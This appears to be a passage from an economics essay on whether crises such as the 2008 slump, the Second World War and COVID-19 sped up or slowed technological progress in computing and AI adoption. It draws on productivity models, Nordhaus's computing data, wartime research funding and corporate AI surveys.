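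According to the model, productivity fell about 8 percentage points behind its trend between 2005 and 2015, and about 6 of those points came from lower spending on research and adoption and from less productive research. The decline began before the crisis. In the model, the decline up to 2007 came mainly from less productive research, and nearly all of the later decline came from the financial shock, which lowered productivity mostly by slowing adoption.

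These shares depend on the model's assumptions, because no national statistic records the pace of adoption directly. There are two reasons to take them fairly seriously. Adoption in the model responds to the business cycle about half as strongly as in the data on the 26 technologies, so the model probably doesn't exaggerate the effect. American fees for licensing new technologies, which reflect spending on adoption, also fell markedly during the recession. Anzoategui and colleagues do not claim that every recession has this effect, and they note that the deep recession of 1981–1982 had no visible effect on productivity.

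In the model, the stock of existing technologies that firms had not yet adopted peaked after the crisis. This resembles Field's account of the 1930s, in which laboratories accumulated techniques for later use. It also suggests that much of the lost adoption was only delayed, and that firms could catch up once demand recovered. If they did, the crisis caused a temporary level shift rather than a slope change.

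### How both results can hold

Hershbein and Kahn found more adoption where the slump was worse, while Anzoategui and colleagues found less adoption in slumps. Both can be true, because the first study compares cities with each other and the second compares slumps with other times. Suppose that without a slump, another 10% of firms in every city would have adopted some program within two years, but in the slump only 7% do in hard-hit cities and 5% elsewhere. Adoption is then 2 points higher in the hard-hit cities than in the others, even though the slump lowered it by 3 points there and by 5 points elsewhere.

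Hershbein and Kahn found that the share of job advertisements asking for any level of education rose from 34% in 2007 to an average of 57% in 2010–2015. They removed this national change from their estimates because the spread of online advertising or an older trend could have produced it. They also removed anything else that affected all cities equally, such as scarce credit or smaller research budgets at national companies. The model of Anzoategui and colleagues is designed to capture those effects.

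Timing may also explain some of the difference. A firm that postpones all purchases in 2009 may buy better equipment when it resumes hiring in 2011, so adoption falls in the slump and rises in the recovery. The two studies also cover different technologies, and an office computer needs much less capital than a tunnel kiln. AI software today is cheap to try but expensive to build a business around, so it could resemble either. Firms' automation plans in 2020 provide a more recent test.

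The economy-wide result matters more for the overall pace of adoption, though the evidence for it is weaker. The city comparison mainly shows where a slump pushes firms to change their methods and how long the changes last.

### Machine learning from 2008 to 2012

The current approach to AI took hold in the years after the financial crisis, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use graphics chips for general calculation. In June 2009, when the American recession officially ended, a Princeton group led by Fei-Fei Li presented ImageNet, a collection that then held 3.2 million labelled pictures. That month, researchers at Stanford reported that graphics chips trained some large neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

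An annual contest in recognising objects in ImageNet pictures began in 2010. Programs could make five guesses for each picture, and the winner missed the right answer 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut the error to 15.3% with a neural network trained on graphics chips, while the next best team had 26.2%. Within a few years, most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

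These dates are consistent with the slump having helped the work, delayed it by a year or two, or made no difference. Nvidia and Li's group had both started before the worst of the crisis, and the Toronto network was of a type that researchers had developed in the late 1980s. The slump could have helped by keeping talented people at university, or by making it easier for Li's group to find online pieceworkers to label its pictures. It could also have done harm through hiring freezes and smaller budgets. There is no obvious comparison group for measuring these effects.

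Timing in a single field would be weak evidence even without these complications. Many technologies are developing at any moment, so some will take off within four years of any crisis. People tend to remember those and forget the ones that stalled. A better test would be to follow many fields through several slumps and check whether those that relied more on outside money fared worse, as Nanda and Nicholas did with industries in the 1930s.

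The years 2008–2012 are also a poor guide to what a slump would do to AI now. Krizhevsky trained the winning ImageNet network in less than a week on two gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars each, so a shortage of capital probably would not have stopped the work. Anthropic now spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute and infrastructure. The Depression studies suggest that research suffers most where it depends on outside investors, so warnings of an AI investment bust deserve more weight than the history of ImageNet would suggest.

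## The Second World War and the growth of computing

The Second World War is a harder test of the autonomous trend view than a slump, because governments spent heavily on research while also destroying laboratories and taking scientists away from their own projects. AI did not yet exist as a field, but computing is a good case to study because cheap computing later became one of AI's main inputs. Economists have also estimated the speed and price of calculating machines back to the nineteenth century.

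### A curve through two world wars

In a talk at Stanford during the 2009 recession, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson said that the Great Depression and both world wars had no meaningful impact on the growth of computing power per dollar (Stanford eCorner, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, 2009). He saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy" in Kurzweil's graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the previous hundred years. The graph's vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points follow a line that bends slightly upwards, from mechanical devices through relays and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

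Kurzweil's explanation is that computers help people to design better computers. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, writes W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N for the resources that people devote to computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to both computing power and resources. Together these give

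rate of change of W = c × N × W

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is therefore c × N. Because N itself grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, and this is why the line on the graph bends upwards. Kurzweil reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005.

In this model, a war or a slump can affect computing. Halving N for one year would shift the level of knowledge, and raising it permanently would change the slope. Kurzweil writes that recessions are a fairly weak cycle and that output "snaps back" afterwards, but he is describing the whole economy, and the equations for computing contain no such recovery. The claim that wars had no effect on computing therefore depends on the historical data.

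### A break in the 1940s

The economist William Nordhaus assembled such data and reached a different conclusion. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he estimated that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the war, and that computing power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The prewar gain works out to about 2.3% a year, or one doubling every 30 years, compared with one every 19 months after 1940. At the prewar rate, computing power would have risen about fourfold between 1940 and 2001, instead of about 400 billion-fold.

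The fuller version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), covers 253 devices. It sets the speed of hand calculation at 1, roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The cost of computing includes the price of the machine, spread over its working life, and the cost of running it. The table gives the median device's speed in each period and the average yearly change in cost since the previous period.

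| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Yearly change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | −3.8% |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | −1.1% |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | −5.3% |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | −38.9% |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | −42.7% |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | −31.1% |

The cost changes are logarithmic rates, so −38.9% means cost fell by about a third each year. Speed rose first, by a factor of more than 90 between the first four decades of the century and the 1940s. Cost fell much less then, because the early electronic machines were enormous and expensive. Cost began to fall steeply only in the 1950s, as peacetime manufacturers developed the technology.

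These figures are hard to reconcile with a smooth curve. Kurzweil's fitted formula implies that the computing power $1,000 could buy rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, puts the gain in speed over hand calculation in the same years at a thousandfold. According to Nordhaus, the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times faster than a person calculating by hand.

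Part of the gap may come from the choice of machines, since Kurzweil plots the best value of each period and Nordhaus's table uses medians. But Nordhaus also had better data. In a later draft of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) explains that he started with Moravec's figures, found them poorly documented and sometimes wrong, and went back to the original sources. A 1946 competition in Tokyo also suggests that the mechanical age had achieved little. A champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four of five contests. Adding 50 numbers took the abacus user 75 seconds on average and the calculator operator 120.

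Nordhaus's pre-war data are crude. They cover 32 technologies from before 1940, and Nordhaus considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three, but an error of that size could not produce a jump of more than 90 times.

A more worrying possibility is that the break comes from a change in measurement. Nordhaus rated machines from before about 1944 by how fast they added, and later ones by broader tests. To check whether joining these tests had distorted the results, he timed a modern personal computer on simple additions and multiplications. It was 470 billion times faster than a person, compared with 410 billion in the joined series, which is close enough to rule out the change of tests as an explanation for the break.

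The date of the break is less certain than its existence. The 2002 draft placed it at 1940, before the United States entered the war. The 2007 article found 1944 the most likely year but could not clearly distinguish it from the years around it. The 2007 article's estimate of later growth, 45% a year, is a logarithmic rate equivalent to about 57% in ordinary compounding, so it is close to Nordhaus's earlier estimate of 55%. The rate also varied a great deal in peacetime. On the logarithmic scale, the cost of computing fell by 22% a year from 1975 to 1985 and by 74% a year from 1985 to 1995. This second acceleration happened without a world war, which is a reason to look for causes of the first one besides the fighting.

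### The first electronic computers

The large gains in speed came from replacing gears and relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) with vacuum tubes. A vacuum tube has no moving parts and can switch a current thousands of times faster. If engineers were about to make this change anyway, the war affected only when it happened.

Several people had begun building computing machines before their countries entered the war. At Bell Laboratories in New York, George Stibitz built a relay calculator that telephone engineers were using by early 1940. Konrad Zuse started building calculating machines in Berlin in 1936 and in 1941 finished the Z3, which had more than 2,000 relays and followed a program punched into film. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry demonstrated a small electronic prototype in 1939 and by 1942 had built a larger machine, with about 300 vacuum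 tubes, to solve systems of equations. None of these machines was a general-purpose electronic computer, but their builders had already worked out much of what one would need.

The war hurt two of these projects. Atanasoff left Iowa for naval research in 1942, and nobody finished his machine. The German authorities refused to pay for an electronic successor to the Z3, and an air raid destroyed the Z3 itself in 1943.

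Other projects would probably not have existed so soon without the war. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, designed Colossus to help break German teleprinter ciphers, and it began operating in early 1944. The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC to calculate artillery tables. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* describes ENIAC as the first general-purpose digital computer. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do some 5,000 additions a second. Many engineers doubted that a machine with so many fragile parts would run for long without failing, and a peacetime sponsor would have had less reason to take that risk. ENIAC was not ready until late 1945, after the fighting had ended.

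The war also spread useful skills. Radar engineers learned to handle very short electrical pulses, and builders of early computers adapted a radar component, the mercury delay line, for use as memory. But secrecy limited what people could learn from wartime work. Britain dismantled most of its Colossus machines and hid their existence until the 1970s, so people who had not worked on them learned little from them.

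On this evidence, the war probably brought electronic computing forward by some years, though nobody can say how many. If it was five years, and computing per dollar grew 57% a year, then $1,000 in any later year would have bought nine or ten times as much computing as it would have without the war. That is a large effect, but it is a level shift, since computing would have followed the same steep path five years later. The war changed the slope only if it explains why growth stayed fast for the next 60 years. Military money was part of the reason in the 1950s, but it explains the personal computers of the 1990s much less convincingly.

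Nordhaus's findings are compatible with a weaker version of the autonomous trend view that doesn't assume a smooth curve. In this version, a technology's own possibilities largely determine how fast it can improve, and outside events influence when people move to the next one. The 1940s contradict the stronger claim made by Kurzweil and Jurvetson. The data are less informative about the Depression because the table treats 1900–1939 as a single period.

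### The American research office

There are too few individual computers to test statistically how the war affected research, but such a test is possible for the wider American research effort. Before the war, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to fund weapons research, and in 1941 Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The office ran few laboratories itself and paid firms and universities to do the work.

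For *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat collected the records of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 contracts with 461 contractors, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share and almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

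The money went to technologies very different from those inventors had worked on before. The table shows the office's six largest patent classes and compares their share of the office's patents with their share of all American patents from 1933 to 1940.

| Patent class | Share of the office's patents | Share of patents, 1933–1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Ammunition and explosives | 5.8% | 0.2% |
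| Circuits for electric lamps and discharge tubes | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Wave transmission lines and networks | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Radio antennas | 3.4% | 0.2% |

Most of these classes involve electronics or communications. The office also supported early computing, jet engines, the mass production of penicillin and new treatments for malaria.

A crisis of this kind changes both the amount of research and its direction, and the two effects are hard to separate. New money increases the amount, but the supply of physicists can't double in two years, so much of the work on radar had to come from people who would otherwise have worked on something else. According to Gross and Sampat (2020), an earlier version of the study, the office's projects had involved 78% of the leading American physicists and 52% of the leading chemists by the autumn of 1941, before the attack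 on Pearl Harbor. Patent counts do not include the work these scientists put aside.

### Effects that grew after the war

To measure the lasting effect, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded, and followed patenting from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with larger and smaller shares followed the same trend before 1940 but diverged afterwards. Relative to pre-war levels, a cluster with twice the share of funded patents was producing about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

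Middlesex County is the extreme case. The office set up its main radar laboratory there, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and funded 45% of the county's communications patents between 1941 and 1948. Communications patenting grew nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back to its old level when the war ended, so in 1948 the war's effect would have looked temporary. Patenting then rose again, and by 1965 it was more than ten times its pre-war level.

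The programme lasted five years, but its effects were still growing 25 years later. Gross and Sampat conclude that the research drew in other firms and inventors, whose presence attracted still more. They found more new firms, more firms moving in from elsewhere, and local inventors citing each other's patents more often. They also tested three simpler explanations. The extra patents did not mostly cite the office's inventions, so they were not direct follow-ups, and they did not come mainly from the firms that had held its contracts. Continued military funding was not the main reason either, because growth was similar in clusters that received little government money after the war. Gross and Sampat's explanation rests partly on eliminating these others, but it fits what is known about the electronics industry around Boston.

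The office did not place its contracts at random. If it had chosen places and technologies that were about to boom, the comparison would make the war appear to have caused growth that was coming anyway. Gross and Sampat argue that the office chose projects for their use in the current war. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for a future war. The matching trends before 1940 support this argument, but they can't rule out that electronics was about to boom everywhere, in which case places already strong in research would have gained most. The earlier version of the study found that the whole effect came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so the programme strengthened existing centres of invention.

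The clusters also don't show how much invention the country gained. An engineer who moved from Ohio to Boston would raise patenting in Boston and lower it in Ohio, and patenting did decline after the war in clusters with little funding. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared countries. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded classes rose over 50% more than patenting in the same classes in Britain and France, relative to classes without funding. Within the American patent system, patenting in the most heavily funded classes rose nearly 80% more among American inventors than among foreign ones.

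The comparison between countries is good evidence of a lasting shift in invention towards electronics and communications. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of invention, because it measures how the funded classes grew relative to others. The war also affected the three countries very differently. France spent four years under occupation, while Britain had a large radar programme of its own, which would make the American effect look smaller than it was. Cold War spending may explain part of the later gap, since the comparison does not separate it from the wartime programme.

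The change in the direction of research may be the more relevant result for AI. The war pushed research towards electronics and communications, which supplied the parts and engineers for the computers that AI later needed. This was partly luck, because the office wanted radar in 1940 and had no plan for thinking machines. An equally large programme aimed at explosives or synthetic rubber would have done much less for computing.

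### Learning by making weapons

Governments at war also buy enormous quantities of goods. This demand should make the goods cheaper under Wright's law but not under Moore's law, so wartime data can help to distinguish the two laws, which is hard to do when production grows smoothly.

Wartime production was uneven. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month by September. Output then fell sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak. The labour hours needed for each car fell more or less continuously throughout. Experience (the total number of cars made so far) rose quickly in 1943 and slowly afterwards, so researchers can separate its effect from that of time by testing whether costs fell faster in months when experience grew faster.

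Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, did this for hundreds of American war products. They used the formula

cost = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−a × t)

where Z is experience, t is time, b measures how strongly experience lowers cost and a is the rate at which cost falls regardless of experience. Wright's law corresponds to a = 0 and Moore's law to b = 0.

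The war also made it less likely that falling costs were raising production, rather than the reverse, because military planners ordered what the fighting required. By March 1942 the War Production Board, which oversaw industry, had dropped price from its criteria for awarding contracts and put speed of delivery first. Cost may still have influenced the choice between two similar aircraft, but it did not determine the size of the war effort.

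The three sets of data gave these results:

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall in cost with each doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices, by branch | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the first set, experience grew by about 20% a month. Multiplying this by b (0.217) gives a fall of 4.4% a month, and the time trend adds 2.2%, for a total of 6.6%. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally overall.

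The evidence from aircraft, ships and vehicles is the strongest. The contract prices cover only a few branches, and the effect of experience disappears once each branch is allowed its own time trend. For the 523 products, the researchers knew the cost at only two dates and had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Other reasonable assumptions raise the share due to time, though never above about 70%. The results also vary widely between products, so a rush of orders would lower costs a lot for some and almost not at all for others.

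Neither law alone fits the war. A surge in demand brings cost reductions forward, but about half of the progress would have come without it. The time trend also includes all improvements that did not depend on how many units a factory made, such as better machine tools or methods borrowed from another industry.

However, experience in production cannot explain the break in computing that came with electronics. Britain had only ten Colossus machines by the end of the war, and the US Army had one ENIAC. Mechanical calculators had been mass-produced earlier, but their performance improved little. On Nordhaus's figures, manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, nearly seven doublings. Yet the typical cost of a calculation in 1900–1939 was only 37% lower than in the late nineteenth century.

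Lafond and colleagues warn that many wartime factories mass-produced fixed designs, so the results may not apply to products that change with each generation. AI chips typically change every year or two. A government that ordered millions of the current chip in an emergency could expect a lower price for that chip, but much less help in designing the next one.

### Factories under pressure

Urgency may have improved factories beyond what they gained from experience alone. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki studied American aircraft plants, using changes in military strategy to identify shifts in demand unrelated to how well a plant was run. Productivity rose when orders rose, and most of the gain came in plants that were already close to full capacity. Managers who could not add another shift reorganised production, bought more parts from other firms and worked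 to reduce absenteeism. The railways of the 1930s had also improved under constraint, though they were short of customers and money for new equipment rather than capacity.

Field, whose earlier work credited the 1930s with exceptional progress, argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war. Factories switched abruptly to goods they had never made, and Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off most of the natural rubber supply. Materials and parts arrived late or in the wrong proportions, so some plants stood idle while others hoarded supplies. Much of what workers learned was also useless after the war, when there was little demand for military goods such as bombers.

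Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. Suppose a car factory has a productivity of 100 in 1941, then switches to bombers, starting at 40 and reaching 80 by 1944. A study of aircraft production would show that its productivity doubled, but the factory is still less productive than it was before the war. When it goes back to making cars, most of its skill with bombers is of little use. Studies of falling costs in war production measure from the difficult start, so they leave out the loss from switching.

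Comparing national figures for 1941 and 1948 avoids this problem, since in both years most factories were making civilian goods. In the data Field used for the 1930s, productivity outside farming grew at most about half as fast between those years as it had from 1929 to 1941. This does not prove that the war slowed productivity growth, but it is evidence against the idea that mobilisation sped up technology across the economy. Electronics improved quickly while gains elsewhere were slow, as one would expect if the war had drawn scientists, engineers and materials towards a few urgent problems.

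## COVID-19 and the use of AI by firms

COVID-19 was the first worldwide crisis to begin when ordinary firms could already buy modern AI off the shelf. When offices closed in early 2020, managers had new reasons to automate call centres, forecast erratic demand and run warehouses with fewer people. The products available were modest by later standards, mainly fraud detection, sales forecasts and chatbots with a narrow range of answers. Only 16% of respondents to McKinsey's June 2020 survey, published as *The state of AI in 2020* (2020), said that their companies had taken deep learning (neural networks with many layers) beyond the pilot stage.

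Within a year, many executives were saying, as Ramchandran did, that the pandemic had sped up the spread of AI. Much of the early evidence came from companies that sell AI or advice about it.

### What executives reported

In October 2020, the accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 1,032 American executives involved in their companies' AI strategies. In PwC's *2021 AI Predictions*, 52% said they had accelerated their approach to AI in the wake of the crisis. Of these, 40%, or about a fifth of the whole sample, named higher investment in AI as a main change.

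KPMG polled 950 business and IT decision-makers in January 2021 for *Thriving in an AI World* (2021). All had at least a moderate knowledge of AI, and most worked for organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more. Half of the respondents said that their organisation had sped up AI adoption in response to the pandemic, and the share was 72% among those in industrial manufacturing.

For *The Current State of AI 2021* (2021), Appen, which sells labelled data for training AI, worked with the polling company Harris Poll to survey 501 business and technical leaders at companies with at least 100 employees. According to an article reposted by the IT trade association CompTIA, 55% had accelerated their AI strategy in 2020 because of COVID-19, and 67% expected to accelerate it further.

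The largest of these surveys is IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2021* (2021). IBM, which sells AI software and services, commissioned the pollster Morning Consult to survey 5,501 people in 15 countries in April 2021, all of whom had a say in their firm's IT decisions.

| Survey | Who answered | Share that had sped up AI |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, October 2020 | US executives involved in AI strategy | 52% |
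| KPMG, January 2021 | Decision-makers who knew about AI, mostly at very large firms | 50% |
| Appen, published June 2021 | Senior staff at firms with 100 or more employees | 55% |
| IBM, April 2021 | IT decision-makers at firms of all sizes | 43% |

Two accounts of Appen's 2020 survey differ by several points on the share of companies that had accelerated their AI strategies. Kerri Reynolds, an Appen executive, put it at 41% (Reynolds, in *COVID-19 increased the use of AI. Here's why it's here to stay*), while Appen's press release gave it as "nearly 50 percent".

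Appen also found that the share of firms planning to spend between $500,000 and $5 million on AI rose from 34% in 2020 to just over half in 2021, according to Fortune's *Why companies are spending more on A.I* (2021). This 55% increase is separate from the 55% of firms that had accelerated their plans. Some of the extra money may have gone on fixing existing models. In the same survey, 87% of companies planned to update their models at least every quarter, up from 80%. McKinsey had found in 2020 that firms with many AI systems were especially likely to report that some had performed badly since the pandemic began, presumably because customers no longer behaved as they did in the training data.

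### Why faster plans need not mean more use

A firm can accelerate its AI plans by moving a pilot project from 2022 to 2021 or by adding a second chatbot to its website, but neither changes the share of firms that use AI. To answer the question, respondents also have to guess what their firm would have done without a pandemic.

In IBM's survey, 43% of respondents said that their company had sped up its AI rollout because of COVID-19, but only 31% said that it had deployed any AI. Even if every firm that had deployed AI had also accelerated, at least 12% of all firms, or more than a quarter of those that reported accelerating, had sped up a rollout without deploying anything yet.

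The share of firms that sped up their use of AI also has to be compared with the share that slowed down. In McKinsey's 2020 survey of firms that already used AI, half said that the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, 27% had increased it and slightly fewer had cut it, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, a statistical review published by Stanford University. Among the firms that already earned the most from AI, a majority had invested more. A survey by S&P Global's 451 Research unit found that 28% of American companies had slowed their AI rollout in response to the pandemic, as had 40% of companies elsewhere.

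AI projects often failed to reach production, even at companies with large AI budgets. BigDATAwire's *Companies Going 'All In' on AI, Appen Study Says* (2021) reports that companies spending more than $3 million a year on AI put 49% of their projects into production, while those spending less than $500,000 put about a third into production. An executive could therefore truthfully report an accelerated AI strategy and still have no working system a year later.

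PwC and KPMG questioned people who worked on AI or knew about it, so their samples leave out many firms that had never considered it. Sellers of AI services also have an interest in the results. Appen (2021) announced that organisations with an external data provider, such as Appen itself, were twice as likely as others to have accelerated their AI work significantly. Firms with ambitious AI plans need more data, so this doesn't show that buying data speeds up AI work.

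Later evidence shows that managers can greatly overestimate how soon AI will change their firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest of McKinsey's yearly surveys, reports that in 2025, 32% of respondents at firms using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Results were similar among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the gap. Cutting jobs is not the same as adopting AI, but firms can announce either change much more easily than they can carry it out.

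### Measures that barely moved

IBM reported that 31% of firms were using AI in April 2021, similar to its result in 2020. IBM described adoption as "basically flat" when it announced the survey.

A survey by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher, had a similar result. Vanian (2021), in *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020*, reports that 26% of respondents had AI products that earned revenue, about the same as in 2019. The share evaluating or testing AI, 35%, had also hardly changed. But the sample had tripled to 3,754 people, and O'Reilly's vice president Rachel Roumeliotis suspected that many of the newcomers were beginners. If 38% of the kind of people surveyed before now had such products, but only 20% of the newcomers did, the average would still be 26%, so the flat result could hide real growth. Roumeliotis also knew of companies that had postponed AI projects to save money.

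In the surveys that S&P Global reported, 57% of companies had machine learning in production or at the trial stage in 2020 and 59% in 2021.

The evidence of acceleration is better in the United States. S&P Global reported that American adoption rose by about 9 percentage points in a year, so the small worldwide rise implies little growth or even a fall elsewhere. In PwC's *Navigating the top 5 AI trends facing your business*, 25% of the American companies surveyed had adopted AI widely, up from 18% a year earlier. PwC surveyed only companies already using AI, so this increase came from firms extending their use rather than starting. Neither result shows that adoption rose faster than it would have without the pandemic, because a technology at this stage would normally spread quickly.

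### McKinsey's yearly figure

McKinsey has asked companies about their use of AI every year since 2017, which makes its survey the most useful for comparing the pandemic with other periods. The table combines figures from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) and from Tinkoff and colleagues. McKinsey changed its definition of AI use three times.

| Year | Share of respondents whose organisation used AI | What counted as use |
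|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | AI in a core part of the business or at scale |
| 2018 | 47% | At least one AI capability built into a process or product |
| 2019 | 58% | Same as 2018 |
| 2020 | 50% | AI adopted in at least one business function |
| 2021 | 56% | Same as 2020 |
| 2022 | 50% | Same as 2020 |
| 2023 | 55% | Same as 2020 |
| 2024 | 72%, then 78% | Same as 2020 |
| 2025 | 88% | Regular use in at least one business function |
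| 2026 | 89% | Same as 2025 |

The share of firms using AI fell from 58% to 50% in McKinsey's 2020 survey, but this probably means little because McKinsey had reworded the question. The definition stayed the same from then on, and the 2020 survey took place in June, only a few months into the pandemic, so 50% is a reasonable starting point for comparison. Two years later the share was 50% again.

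The rise to 56% in 2021 and the fall that followed probably reflect a somewhat different mix of people answering McKinsey's survey each year. The survey is online, and McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of world output, which cannot correct for differences between the firms that reply and those that don't. Chance alone would rarely produce a six-point swing in random samples of this size (2,395 people in 2020, 1,843 in 2021 and 1,492 in 2022). The rise itself may be genuine, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) found that it was largest among companies with headquarters in emerging economies, where adoption went from 45% to 57%. But if both the rise and the fall were real, about one in nine organisations using AI in 2021 had given it up by 2022, which is hard to believe.

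Firms that already used AI may have used more of it. The average number of AI capabilities in use, such as computer vision or text understanding, rose from 2.3 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2020 and 3.9 in 2021, then slipped to 3.8 in 2022. The 2020 survey took place in June, so much of the first increase must have come before the pandemic. McKinsey also lengthened its list of capabilities from 9 in 2018 to 15 in 2022, which would raise the average even if firms changed nothing. The figures are therefore weak evidence that existing users expanded their use of AI in 2020 and 2021 while few new firms adopted it.

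Adoption grew much faster in the years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The figure was still 55% in 2023 but rose to 88% by 2025, an increase of 33 points, compared with none between 2020 and 2022. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* attributes the growth largely to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The 2025 survey had 1,993 participants in 105 countries, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, so it was similar in size to the earlier ones, and a change of sample is unlikely to explain the increase. The change of wording in 2025 probably did not inflate the figure either, since "regular use" is, if anything, a stricter test than adoption.

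Part of the difference is that it became easier for a firm to count as a user. In 2020 a company usually needed data, specialists and a project, whereas by 2024 a marketing team with chatbot subscriptions was enough. The adoption rate also has little room left to rise, so how extensively firms use AI is now more informative. In 2026, 44% of organisations using AI had at least begun to expand it across the enterprise, up from 38% in 2025.

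In Saadi Sedik and Yoo's study, robot purchases rose only in the second and third years after an epidemic, so the pandemic's effect on AI adoption could also have been delayed. But in 2023, three years after the outbreak, McKinsey's figure was only five points higher than in 2020, no more than its ordinary fluctuation. Firms that moved their records and customers online in 2020 may also have found AI easier to adopt in 2024, but this is harder to test because almost every firm went through both the pandemic and the arrival of generative AI.

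These are all private surveys, and the levels of AI use they report are less reliable than the trends. National statistical offices, which sample many more small firms, generally report much lower rates of AI use.

### Investment and hiring in 2020

The AI Index 2021 put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $67.9 billion in 2020, 40% more than in 2019. Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), a news article from the Stanford institute behind the index, reports an increase of about 12% the year before. On these totals alone, investment seems to have risen above its earlier trend.

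Mergers and acquisitions rose from $8.5 billion to $18.9 billion, which accounts for more than half of the total increase of $19 billion. The AI Index gives two examples, Nvidia's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox and the consultancy Capgemini's purchase of the engineering firm Altran. Both buyers announced their deals in 2019, before the pandemic. Buying an existing company changes who owns the technology without necessarily adding money for research.

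Private investment in AI companies, a better guide to new money, grew by 9.3% in 2020 to $42.2 billion, after growing by 59% in 2018 and 5.7% in 2019. Because growth varied so much before the pandemic, the 2020 figure gives no sign that the pandemic sped it up or slowed it down. The number of newly funded companies fell in 2020 for the third year in a row, so that decline began before the pandemic.

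Private investment in AI shifted toward biotechnology in 2020. Companies working on drugs, cancer and molecules received more than $13.8 billion, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. That was an increase of nearly $11 billion, while all private investment in AI rose by less than $4 billion. If both figures cover the same companies, investment in the rest of the field fell by about $7 billion, or roughly a fifth. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped steer the AI Index, thought that AI was on a long growth trend and that the pandemic was accelerating it, especially in biotechnology. The investment figures support the second claim better than the first.

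The evidence from hiring is also mixed. The AI Index used LinkedIn data to count members with AI skills who started new jobs, as a share of all members. Across 14 countries, this rate was on average 2.2 times as high in 2020 as in 2016, and it rose in every country during 2020. Steady growth of about 22% a year would produce the same increase over four years, so we can't tell from the average whether 2020 was unusual.

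In the United States, advertised AI jobs fell by about 8%, from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020. Their share of all job advertisements also fell, for the first time in six years, so the general collapse in hiring does not fully explain the drop. Brynjolfsson found the drop surprising and suggested that the American market was more mature. That would not obviously explain why the slowdown came in the year of the pandemic, though one year of data cannot settle the matter. Employers can train existing staff or buy finished software instead of hiring, but the fall is still hard to reconcile with half of American executives having sped up their AI plans.

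### Remote work and the tools for it

Other digital tools spread much more clearly than AI. In spring 2020, American workers did roughly half of all paid work from home. *Demand-Driven Technical Change* (Davis, Bloom and Codreanu, 2026) reports that the share of full paid workdays at home has settled at 25 to 30% since 2023, about four times its pre-pandemic level. It cites evidence that employers and staff were, on average, pleasantly surprised by how well working from home went, which would explain why the change outlasted the emergency.

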